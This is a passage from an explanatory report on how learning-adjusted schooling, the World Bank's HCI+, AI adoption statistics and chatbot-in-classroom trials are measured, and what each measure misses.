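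Some test scores go through several conversions to reach the global scale. The Center for Global Development traced the steps for PASEC, a regional test mainly for French-speaking African countries. Researchers used results from Togo to convert 2014 scores to the 2006 version of PASEC, results from Mauritius to convert those to another African test, SACMEQ, and results from Botswana to convert those to the global scale. Anything unusual about pupils in one of these three countries would distort the scores of every country converted through it.

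The Center could check the results after seven countries took a new version, designed for poorer countries, of PISA, the international test for 15-year-olds. When the Center converted their results to the global scale, the scores differed considerably from those the World Bank had published, by about 100 points for Cambodia and more than 50 for Zambia and Senegal. The Center equated these differences to losing 1.0 to 1.5 learning-adjusted years overnight. Ghana's figure is also unstable. Angrist and Djankov's team give it a primary school score of only 229, equivalent to 4.3 learning-adjusted years rather than 5.5.

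Researchers have partly answered this criticism. Angrist and colleagues link tests only if they cover the same subject and level of schooling and were given in nearby years, and they publish margins of error. Filmer and colleagues found that comparisons between countries held up when they used different international tests. Other researchers have built separate datasets. One, in Altinok and Diebolt's *Cliometrics of Learning-Adjusted Years of Schooling* (2023), covers 1970 to 2020.

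These answers are more convincing for broad patterns than for single countries. In the harmonised data for the Middle East and North Africa, for example, primary enrolment rose from 95 percent in 2000 to 99 percent by 2010, while the average score stayed around 380 until 2015. An error in one country's score would hardly affect that regional pattern, though it could easily change whether Senegal ranks above Zambia.

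### Half credit for the lowest scores

LAYS also gives substantial credit to countries whose pupils learn little, because it divides their average score by 625. A better test would not fix this. Angrist, Djankov and colleagues use 300 as their benchmark for low performance, but a country whose pupils average 300 gets 48 percent of the credit for each year (300 ÷ 625). The country with 97 percent learning poverty has 6.3 learning-adjusted years, even though almost none of its 10-year-olds can read a simple text.

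This happens because a score of zero on these tests doesn't mean "knows nothing". The people who design a test choose the numbers on its scale, often by setting the average to 500. Dividing one score by another is therefore a little like saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C. The answer depends on where the scale happens to start. If credit started at 300 instead of zero, the results would look very different:

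| Average score | Credit per year, counting from 0 | Credit per year, counting from 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48% | 0% |
| 400 | 64% | 31% |
| 500 | 80% | 62% |
| 625 | 100% | 100% |

Starting the scale at 300 would be too harsh, since pupils who score 300 have learned something, but starting at zero rewards attendance without learning. Suppose children in a country average 10 years of school and a score of 300, which gives 4.8 learning-adjusted years of school (LAYS). If the government adds an eleventh year in which nobody learns anything, the score stays at 300 but LAYS rises by 0.48. Getting the same increase through better teaching would mean raising the average score by 30 points, which is a large improvement. The extra year would not change learning poverty.

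The choice of zero largely determines whether more school places or better lessons look like the better use of money, so it matters a great deal to a minister choosing between them. It matters less for ranking countries, since pupils who score higher earn more credit under either version.

### How much is a year worth without the learning?

The Center for Global Development also doubts that anyone knows the right exchange rate between time in school and test scores. LAYS treats one year of full learning as worth two years of half learning, everywhere and for every purpose. The Center compared low- and lower-middle-income countries and found no relationship between harmonised test scores and how much an extra year of school raised wages. It also points to benefits that test scores miss, such as those in the Ghanaian scholarship lottery.

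Filmer and colleagues argue that LAYS can improve on a plain count of years of schooling without being perfect. They found that it better predicts important outcomes and gives governments a reason to care about quality. Angrist, Djankov and colleagues found that their measure, which includes learning, is more closely associated with economic growth than two widely used alternatives.

The disagreement comes partly from asking different questions. Growth comparisons suggest that countries where pupils learn more tend to do better economically. The wage comparison is about whether a year of school raises an individual's pay more in a country with better schools, but pay also depends on how scarce educated workers are there. Neither comparison shows that the exchange rate should be one to one. The Center suggests asking citizens what they value, as health economists do for the quality-adjusted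 life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life. It notes that the QALY took 25 years to develop.

### Comparing programmes by cost

LAYS can also measure what a single programme achieves. Some evaluations report extra years in school, and others report test score gains in standard deviations (SD). *How to improve education outcomes most efficiently?* (Angrist, Evans and colleagues, 2020) converted results from 150 impact evaluations in 46 countries into learning-adjusted years, then divided them by cost where cost data could be found.

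Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A scholarship costs $200 and keeps a child in school for one more year, in a country whose pupils average 300 on tests. The scholarship adds 0.48 of a learning-adjusted year, or 0.24 per $100. A reading programme costs $5 per child and raises scores by 0.1 SD. If pupils in a top school system gain 0.8 SD in a normal year, 0.1 SD is an eighth of a year. The programme therefore adds 2.5 learning-adjusted years per $100, about ten times as much as the scholarship.

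The most cost-effective programmes in the real comparison delivered the equivalent of three years of high-quality schooling per $100, while some other types of programme delivered none. A later version of the study, *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently* (2023), also reports that many programmes are not cost-effective. The three-year figure is a rate per $100, however, not the gain for each child. In the invented example, each child gained an eighth of a year for $5, which works out to 2.5 years per $100, but spending $100 on one child would not produce twenty times the gain.

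The conversion also depends heavily on the test. Researchers can use a control group's progress to estimate how much children learn in a normal year of school, but the Center for Global Development points out that this misleads when the test covers only a small part of what they learn. If a test covers only letter sounds, and ordinary lessons barely teach them, the control group makes little progress and a small gain can look like a whole year of schooling.

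Programmes that only aim to keep children in school raise another difficulty. The Center imagines identical scholarships in Kenya and Malawi, each keeping the same number of girls in school for two more years. Kenya's pupils learn more, so its programme is credited with more learning-adjusted years even though both programmes achieved their aim. A funder who wants girls to learn should accept that result, but one who mainly wants to delay marriage should probably compare years in school or the number of early marriages.

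### Inferring what people learn at work

On 12 February 2026 the World Bank launched the Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+), which estimates how much human capital (the health, knowledge and skills that make people productive) a child born today can expect to gain from health, education and work by age 65. The earlier index stopped at age 18. The new one runs from 0 to 325, and a score 10 points higher means roughly 10 percent higher future earnings, according to *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026).

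| | Maximum | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Health: adult survival and children's growth | 50 | 39 |
| Education: learning-adjusted years and completed higher education | 188 | 80 |
| Work: employment and type of job | 87 | 31 |
| Total | 325 | 151 |

Ghana's components add up to 150 because of rounding. The education score gives 12 points for each learning-adjusted year of schooling (LAYS), so it also gives half credit for very low scores.

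No one tests adults for the work score. The World Bank's *Reproducibility Package for the Human Capital Index Plus* shows that it infers learning from whether people have a job and what kind. For ages 25 to 64, the calculation amounts to:

**Work score = 20 × (3 × share in wage jobs + 1.8 × share in other work − 1.25 × share not working)**

Each year in a wage job counts as a 3 percent gain in productivity, and each year of other work, such as running a market stall, counts as 1.8 percent. People without a job lose 1.25 percent a year, on the assumption that unused skills fade. The 20 is the average years of experience people in this age group would have if nobody died before 65, and the World Bank lowers it where many people do. The calculation for ages 18 to 24 is similar but uses higher rates of 3.9 and 2 percent.

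Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults have wage jobs, 20 percent work for themselves and 20 percent don't work. The score is 20 × (1.8 + 0.36 − 0.25) = 38.2. If a tenth of all adults then move from self-employment to wage jobs, the score rises to 40.6, whether or not the new jobs teach people a trade.

The rates come from how wages grow with experience. Jedwab, Romer and colleagues studied this pattern in *Human Capital Accumulation at Work*, using data on about 24 million people in 145 countries, and the World Bank estimated its own rates from similar surveys. Stacy explains that wage growth can stand in for growth in skill because, in a competitive labour market, employers pay workers more when they become more productive.

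That reasoning is plausible on average, but wages also rise because some employers pay more for seniority and some workers move to firms that pay everyone better. People who get wage jobs may also differ from those who don't in ways that would have raised their earnings anyway. The World Bank's estimates of how much people learn at work vary widely. Its findings brief puts the share of human capital built at work at roughly half, while Stacy estimates at least 25 percent.

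The HCI+ also uses the same rates everywhere, so a year in a wage job earns the same credit in Germany as in Chad. Yet Jedwab and colleagues found that workers in rich countries appear to gain about twice as much human capital at work as those in poorer ones. Differences between countries in credit for work come mainly from how many people work and how many of them have wage jobs.

The method also affects women's scores. Worldwide, women score higher than men on health and education, but about 20 points lower overall because fewer of them have paid jobs. The index counts a woman who leaves her job to look after her children as losing skill each year, whatever she learns at home. The gap reflects a real difference in how much women are likely to earn, but it is weak evidence about what they can do.

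The World Bank acknowledges that the index is a simplification, and it chose wage employment as its marker of a good job partly because most countries have data on it. About 80 percent of countries have labour market figures from the past two years, while just over half have learning data that recent. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 13 percent of countries have learning data from that period. Using employment is understandable, but it brings back the assumption behind enrolment figures, that people who take part are learning.

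The World Bank (2026) centred the launch on its finding that nutrition, learning or workforce skills had declined in 86 of 129 low- and middle-income countries between 2010 and 2025. The declines in learning come from tests of pupils, but the declines in workforce skills come from changes in employment, and nobody measured whether workers had become less skilled.

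## What do AI adoption figures count, and what do they miss?

AI adoption figures come mainly from logs of what people do on their computers, companies' counts of their own users, and surveys. In late 2025, figures for the United States ranged from 10 to 78 percent, mostly because they counted different things, such as firms, workers or everybody of working age. None of them measures what a person can do, and neither do the newer figures on how deeply people use AI.

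### Microsoft's AI user share

The best-known international figure is Microsoft's AI user share, an estimate of the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. (Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code.) Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

**AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × device factor × mobile factor**

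The first term comes from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. Microsoft looks for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and its own Copilot. It leaves out anyone who used Microsoft's product for less than 90 minutes in a month. The paper sets no minimum for AI use, so a person who opened ChatGPT once seems to count the same as one who worked in it all day.

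In parts of Europe, most people refuse to send Microsoft the data. Microsoft then mixes the country's figure with the world average, giving the world average more weight when more people refuse. Suppose 60 percent of a country's sampled users use AI, the world average is 30 percent, and people in that country share data at half the usual rate. Microsoft would record 45 percent. Countries where many people refuse may therefore look closer to the world average than they are.

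The device factor adjusts for people without a computer. It runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest computers and tablets per working-age person to 1 in the best-equipped tenth of countries. The mobile factor then adds people who use AI on their phones, assuming AI use splits between phones and computers as other web traffic does.

In an invented country, 40 percent of Windows users use AI and the device factor is 0.5, so Microsoft would estimate that 20 percent of people use AI on a computer. Phones carry as much web traffic as computers there, so it would assume that the share using AI on a phone is also 20 percent. Microsoft treats using AI on a phone and using it on a computer as unrelated, so it would put the overlap at 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent, and the final share at 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 percent. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true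 share would be 20 percent. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, though they expect the error to be slight.

Countries with too little data get the average for their region. Nigeria, Ghana, Benin and at least eight other West African countries all have a share of exactly 8.71 percent, so ranking them against each other would be meaningless. The paper's data table also lists each country's share divided by its internet access. By that calculation, 55 percent of Burundians who are online use AI, compared with 45 percent in France. Burundi's figure is high because it is the East African average divided by Burundi's very low internet access. Misra and colleagues leave such countries out of their own analysis of people who are online, but a reader who copies from the table might include them.

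| AI user share | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The values up to March come from the paper and from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). For April to June, the American figure comes from a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and the other figures come from a Thai summary by RYT9 (2026). The Chinese summary gives 70.1 percent for the Emirates, probably by mistake, since that is the previous quarter's figure.

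### Weekly users

AI companies usually report weekly active users. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) puts ChatGPT's at more than 800 million. OpenAI can see its own traffic, so it doesn't need to extrapolate from Windows computers. But it is easier for a company to count accounts than people. A consultant with separate work and home accounts may be counted twice, and a couple who share a login are counted once.

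One company's count also misses people who use only its rivals' products, and adding the companies' counts together would count many people more than once. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimates that about one in five AI users doesn't use ChatGPT in a given month. It also notes that Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, puts the number of ChatGPT users somewhat lower than OpenAI does.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used Similarweb's data to count each visitor to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only once. Its *How people are using GenAI chatbots* reports that average use across the countries it covers rose from about 18 percent of the population in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. In Singapore it rose from 36 to 63 percent. Microsoft's 63.4 percent is not directly comparable, because Microsoft divides by people aged 15 to 64 and the OECD divides by the whole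 population, including children and pensioners. In a country of 100 people, 70 of them aged 15 to 64, 63 percent means 63 users by the OECD's method and 44 by Microsoft's.

OpenAI's national figures are less precise. The company reports that nearly one in five Argentines and "nearly every young adult in Germany" use ChatGPT weekly, but it gives no number for Germany. The same report advertises OpenAI's services to governments, so the company gains from a high count, much as Kenyan schools did when grants depended on their enrolment registers.

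### From 10 to 78 percent in one country

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys for the Federal Reserve. The respondents are firms in the Census Bureau's survey, individuals in the Real-Time Population Survey, and senior executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. The table also includes Microsoft's estimate and the result of an older Census question.

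| United States, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks (Census, old question) | about 10% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work daily in the past week | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks (Census, new question) | about 18% |
| People aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI (Microsoft) | 28% |
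| Workers who used generative AI for work at least once in the past week | 35% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work at all | 41% |
| Workforce employed at firms that use chatbot-style AI models (executives) | 54% |
| Workforce employed at firms that use any AI (executives) | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the variation in adoption figures comes from whether a survey counts firms or people. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have 10 workers each and one has 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 40 percent of its staff use it. The adoption rate is then 10 percent if a survey counts firms, 91 percent if it counts workers whose firm uses AI, and 36 percent if it counts workers who use AI themselves. The American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with at least 250 staff make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

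Adoption figures also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions", and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the rate rising almost at once from about 10 to 17 percent. The new wording caused the jump, since many firms were already using AI for marketing or accounts and had truthfully answered no to the old question.

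The old wording had misled some economists into taking the low American rate as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through firms. It also made Europe look further ahead of the United States, although surveys of workers showed the opposite. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, gives firms a list of eight technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Only about 21 percent of European firms that use AI use it in production. The St. Louis Fed used European patterns to estimate that an any-purpose question would have found a rate of 34 percent in the United States in early 2025. The new question found half that, perhaps because firms recall their AI use better when given a list of named technologies than when asked a single general question.

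Survey respondents may also misreport their use of AI. Allen suggests that staff once had reason to hide it from cautious employers, and that executives may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. The paper also notes that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

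Even polls of workers give different figures. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study by Gallup and two partners that found 28 percent of US employees use AI at least weekly. That is lower than the 35 percent in Allen's figures from a year earlier, although every series Allen follows was rising. The two surveys probably differ in their respondents or in how the questions were asked.

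For most purposes, then, the growth in one series is more informative than its level, provided the question stays the same. Under the new wording, the Census Bureau's AI use rate for all firms rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the autumn of 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, so AI is spreading. The series may now have another break, because an executive order changed the question again. Since 19 October, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the survey has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

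### Reasoning tokens

Someone who asked one question and someone who works with AI all day each add one to a count of users. In its January report, OpenAI tries to measure depth of use instead. The report describes a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. OpenAI measures this gap mainly in reasoning tokens, the small chunks of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. It calls a person's total their use of "thinking capabilities".

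Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI employees average 15 times as many as the typical Plus subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading countries use about three times as many reasoning tokens per person as the lowest-ranked.

Reasoning tokens measure the model's thinking, not the user's. Suppose two trainee accountants have the same subscription. One pastes in a client's records and asks ChatGPT to reconcile them, find the errors and write the report. The other reconciles the records herself and asks about a single entry that she can't explain. The first trainee uses far more reasoning tokens, but the count would be the same whether he had already mastered reconciliation or couldn't do it at all. A vague request that takes four attempts also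 uses more tokens than a clear one that works the first time. The figure could also rise over time with no change in what anyone asked, because OpenAI could release a model that reasons for longer.

OpenAI would presumably reply that it is interested in economic results, not unaided skill. Its report argues that the biggest gains come when people move from asking questions to delegating work. Delegating well is part of skill with AI, but token counts also rise when people delegate badly, for instance when somebody hands over a task and never notices that the result is wrong. Somebody has to check the work to tell good delegation from bad.

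The evidence that heavier use brings greater benefits is thin. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but those people may have had jobs that suit AI better. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning, but OpenAI acknowledges that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there are probably unusually keen. It also describes tokens as only one proxy for depth, alongside the kinds of task people bring and the tools they use. Those measures have a similar problem, since a swimming teacher who has never opened the data analysis tool isn't necessarily missing anything.

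Counting output doesn't show what people can do either. Microsoft reports that uploads of code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, rose from 213 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 380 million a year later. Requests to merge code that involved AI agents, which can carry out long programming tasks largely by themselves, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Microsoft observes that the amount of code can now grow without a matching increase in human effort.

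### Hours saved

Surveys that ask how much time AI saves come closer to measuring a benefit. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed adults in the May 2026 Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work. Generative AI use accounted for 6.3 percent of all work hours, and the time saved equaled 2.2 percent of all work hours.

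For a 40-hour week, that averages about 2.5 hours of AI use and 53 minutes saved per worker. Among workers who use AI, assuming they work typical hours, the averages are about 5.6 hours of use and just under 2 hours saved. These savings are worthwhile, but much smaller than "nearly half of workers use AI" might suggest.

To answer such a question, a worker has to guess how long the job would have taken without AI, and people can be bad at this. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown can't be assumed to apply to today's tools, but there is no obvious reason people would have become better at judging their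 own speed.

Executives see less of an effect from AI than workers do. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Both groups could be right, because a worker who finishes early may take a longer break or check the work more carefully, and neither would necessarily show up in the firm's output.

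Who uses AI also matters. Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that US employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity, but are also more likely to have good jobs already. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching for information and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

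Even an accurate figure for hours saved would measure how people perform with AI's help. An experienced accountant who saves two hours on routine reconciliations has probably lost nothing, but a trainee who saves the same two hours has also missed two hours of practice. Whether that matters depends on what she did with the time.

### Why count at all

Adoption figures cost little to collect and are available quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot in January 2025, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people in China using AI rose from 8 to 20 percent within months, although its data for China are incomplete. A study of whether those people had learned anything would have taken much longer. Microsoft's figures also cover poor countries that most surveys miss, though the company acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect".

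Adoption counts can also show a government what is holding adoption back. Microsoft estimated that 12 percent of working-age people in Zambia used AI, but 34 percent of those with internet access did, which suggests that lack of access is a bigger barrier than lack of interest. A ministry could act on that without knowing how skilled people are. Comparisons between countries need more care, though. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that an important part of the adoption gap between Europe and the United States comes from differences in who the workers are and what kinds of firms employ them.

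A country with low adoption gets little from AI directly, because people have to use a tool to benefit from it. But this argument for counting users is weaker for AI than for schools. People learned bookkeeping and programming for decades before chatbots existed, so low adoption doesn't mean that a country's people are less competent.

The counts also miss a good deal of use. EIG (2026), an American think tank, notes that workers may not know that their software contains AI, and so wrongly tell surveys that they don't use it. The OECD's method covers only visits to chatbots, so it leaves out AI that companies have built into their own products. Microsoft's list of 19 services has the same gap. An accountant whose bookkeeping package uses AI to sort her invoices without her knowing would be missing from all of these counts, though she might benefit more from AI than somebody who asks a chatbot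 for a recipe once a month.

### Laptops in Peru

Governments have counted access to a technology as educational progress before. In 2005, the non-profit One Laptop per Child began promoting cheap, sturdy laptops for children in poor countries. Peru ran one of the largest programmes and used a lottery to decide which of a group of rural primary schools would get laptops first, so the economist Julian Cristia and colleagues could compare 319 schools as in a randomised trial.

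The programme succeeded in expanding access to computers. Schools that received laptops went from 0.12 to 1.18 computers per pupil, and their pupils used computers much more in class and at home. After about 15 months, these pupils did no better in maths or language than pupils in the control schools. They did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning and verbal fluency, which gave supporters some reason to think that gains at school might come later.

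Santiago Cueto and colleagues, including Cristia, published a follow-up in 2025 that covered 531 schools and ten years of official records. They found no significant effect on academic performance, on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school, or on whether they went to university. They also found some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly. The early gains in reasoning had not lasted, but pupils did become better at using computers. Teachers had received some training but made little use of the laptops in lessons.

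Peru's laptop programme is weak evidence about AI, because few of the schools had internet access and the laptops could not explain a fraction or correct a child's paragraph, as a chatbot can. It is better evidence about what adoption counts miss. A ministry that tracked computers per pupil would have seen a nearly tenfold increase, but the only lasting gain in skill that researchers found was in using the computers.

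## Do students who use a general chatbot learn more?

A general chatbot is an off-the-shelf AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, that gives answers on request. Unlike Peru's laptops, it can teach a pupil directly, but it can also do the whole worksheet for them. Young people use chatbots a lot for schoolwork. Contractor and Reyes cite figures showing that college-age users send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning.

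In trials, some students with a chatbot learned more than students without one, and others learned less. The result seems to depend largely on whether the chatbot does the part of the work that the later test measures.

### Maths practice in a Turkish school

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to pupils at a large secondary school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's curriculum.

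In every session, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Teachers had matched each exam question to a practice problem on the same idea. Practice and exam both counted towards grades, so pupils had a reason to do well on each.

Only the practice part differed between classes. The trial's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes three groups:

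- **No AI.** Pupils had their textbooks and notes.
- **GPT Base.** Pupils had a laptop with a chat window much like ChatGPT's. GPT-4 had the problem in front of it and instructions to tutor the pupil, but also to do what the pupil asked.
- **GPT Tutor.** The chat window looked the same, but GPT-4 also had the correct solution, a list of common mistakes that teachers had written, and instructions to give hints and never the full answer.

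The table gives average scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups are the no-AI average plus the estimated effect of the AI, after allowing for pupils' previous grades.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI switched on | 28.4 | 42.1 (+48%) | 64.5 (+127%) |
| Exam, nobody has AI | 32.1 | 26.7 (−17%) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The 17 percent loss in the exam was among pupils who used GPT Base. The pupils who gained 127 percent in practice were a different group, and they did not do measurably worse in the exam. FutureEd, an American education think tank, summarises the trial as showing that pupils who studied maths with AI learned less than those who did not, but this is true only of the GPT Base group.

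The loss is about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations (SD), which is large for an education programme by Kraft's standard. The simple comparison of averages that Bastani and colleagues preregistered gives a loss of 3.5 points, and other versions of the analysis give between 4 and 7. GPT Tutor's result is null, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

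Pupils also misjudged how they had done. The GPT Base group did worse than the no-AI group but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done better than the no-AI group, but they hadn't. Pupils in both AI groups said they would give up more exam time for the AI's help than pupils who had never used it. A user satisfaction survey would have made both tools look successful.

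The trial has limits as evidence about chatbots today. Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so it didn't measure what they remembered weeks later. GPT-4 was also bad at these problems, answering correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it to solve each one ten times.

In the working paper, GPT-4's reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions, which suggests that wrong answers did not cause most of the drop in exam scores. A more accurate chatbot might do less harm, but the researchers' estimates imply that even one that made no mistakes would have cut exam scores by about 3.5 points. The margin of error on that figure includes zero.

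### Half an hour to learn something new

Contractor and Reyes's trial, described in the first section, took place at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. The 211 students studied and wrote about an unfamiliar topic, with or without AI, then took unaided tests immediately afterwards and a week later. The AI group could use GPT-4o, a newer model than the Turkish pupils used, however they liked.

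Students who could use AI did better on both tests. On the first, the control group got 56.3 percent of the questions right and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. On the second, a week later, the control group got 50 percent right and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 SD. The gain nearly halved in points but fell less in SD because scores on the second, longer test were less spread out. These are intention-to-treat effects, and only about 70 percent of the students with access used the AI. For those who did, the estimated gains were 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

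The later result is less certain than the earlier one. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 7 times in 100. But students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test by using outside help. When Contractor and Reyes leave out everyone who admitted to this, the first gain drops from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, and 97 percent of students came back for it, so the smaller gain measured there is probably more trustworthy.

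A research assistant then read the students' chat logs and sorted those who had used AI by what they used it for. Some only asked it to explain things, some only had it write for them, and some did both. The table shows how far each group was ahead of the control group, in standard deviations (SD).

| | Everyone allowed AI | Explaining only | Both | Writing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI users | | 61% | 27% | 9% |
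| First essay, with AI | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| First test, no AI | +0.28 | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Test a week later, no AI | +0.21 | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |
| Essay a week later, no AI | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |

The students in the last column wrote far better first essays than everyone else, but a week later they showed no benefit. Students who had used AI only for explanations wrote ordinary first essays and seem to have kept most of what they learned.

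This pattern is suggestive, but nine percent of the AI users is only about six students, and their negative scores a week later could easily be chance. Students also chose how to use the AI, and those who had it write the essay may have cared less about the topic. If so, they would have remembered less with any tool.

### Why both results can be right

It is unclear whether study time explains the difference between the two trials' results. Contractor and Reyes kept study time nearly equal between their groups, at about 33 minutes each. The Turkish pupils also had a time limit, and practised for about 40 minutes at most. Pupils with GPT Base averaged 15.5 minutes between their first and last messages, but there is no matching figure for pupils without laptops, so we can't tell whether the chatbot shortened practice.

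The tasks differed more. In Turkey, the exam tested pupils on the same kind of problem that the chatbot would solve for them, so pupils who copied its answers had skipped the work the exam tested. At Middlebury, the chatbot could write the essay, but the tests covered facts and mechanisms in carbon capture or gene editing, which students could still learn by reading even if they handed over some of the writing. Students with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and about 5 points more reading and searching.

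The Turkish pupils and the Middlebury students also asked AI for different things. In the first Turkish session, 38 percent of pupils' opening messages to GPT Base repeated the question and 29 percent asked for the answer. By the fourth session, those shares were 26 and 36 percent. At Middlebury, 56 percent of all the students allowed to use AI had it explain concepts, and 29 percent had it draft text. The difference may be partly because the Turkish pupils were revising something their teacher had already taught, while the Middlebury students were new to their topics and had more to ask about. The Middlebury students were also older and at a selective college, with an average SAT score of nearly 1,400 out of 1,600.

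Study time matters more outside the laboratory. Learning is roughly the time spent studying multiplied by the amount learned per minute, and Contractor and Reyes measured only the second. If AI helps a student learn 20 percent more per minute but she stops after 30 minutes instead of 40, she learns as much as she would in 36 minutes without AI, which is less than if she had studied for the full 40. Contractor and Reyes make this point themselves and don't claim that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. They also cite Strömberg and colleagues, who found that among Chinese secondary pupils, the drop in AI users' exam scores was concentrated in those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored the same.

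### How handing over effort can weaken memory

Psychologists have good reason to expect that copying an answer teaches less than working one out. To solve a problem unaided, a pupil has to recall the method, and recalling something makes it easier to recall again. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) summarises experiments by Roediger and Karpicke in which people read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. Rereading sometimes gave better results straight away, but people who had practised recall remembered more later. A pupil who pastes a problem into a chatbot and copies out the solution is doing something closer to rereading.

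Contractor and Reyes describe another way chatbots can affect learning, through incentives. In their model, a student divides effort between reading and writing, and both produce knowledge. Writing also produces the essay that earns the grade, and a student who knows more writes a better essay. Before AI, even a student who cared only about the grade therefore had to learn. Once a chatbot can write a good enough essay, extra reading no longer improves that student's grade, so the student cuts back on reading as well as writing. Using the chatbot as a tutor has the opposite effect, because students learn more from each minute of reading when they can ask about the difficult parts. Whether AI helps or harms learning depends on which effect is larger, and students who value learning less are more likely to have the chatbot write the essay.

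Using AI may also make people less willing to persist with difficult work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which AI improved people's results in maths and reading while they had it. When they later worked alone, they did worse and gave up sooner. People who had asked the AI for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher than those who had asked for answers, but again they had chosen how to use it, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

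Delegating work to a tool like a calculator does not always harm learning. Researchers call it cognitive offloading when someone delegates a narrow step, such as a multiplication, but still does the reasoning. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with little scrutiny. An accounting student who has a chatbot add up a column of costs has offloaded the arithmetic, but if she has it decide which costs belong there, she skips the part of the job she was there to learn.

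The Turkish chat logs fit this account. Pupils knew arithmetic well enough to catch GPT-4's mistakes in it, yet those mistakes lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. That makes sense if they were copying answers without reading them. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of earlier research, also links over-dependence on chatbots to poorer memory.

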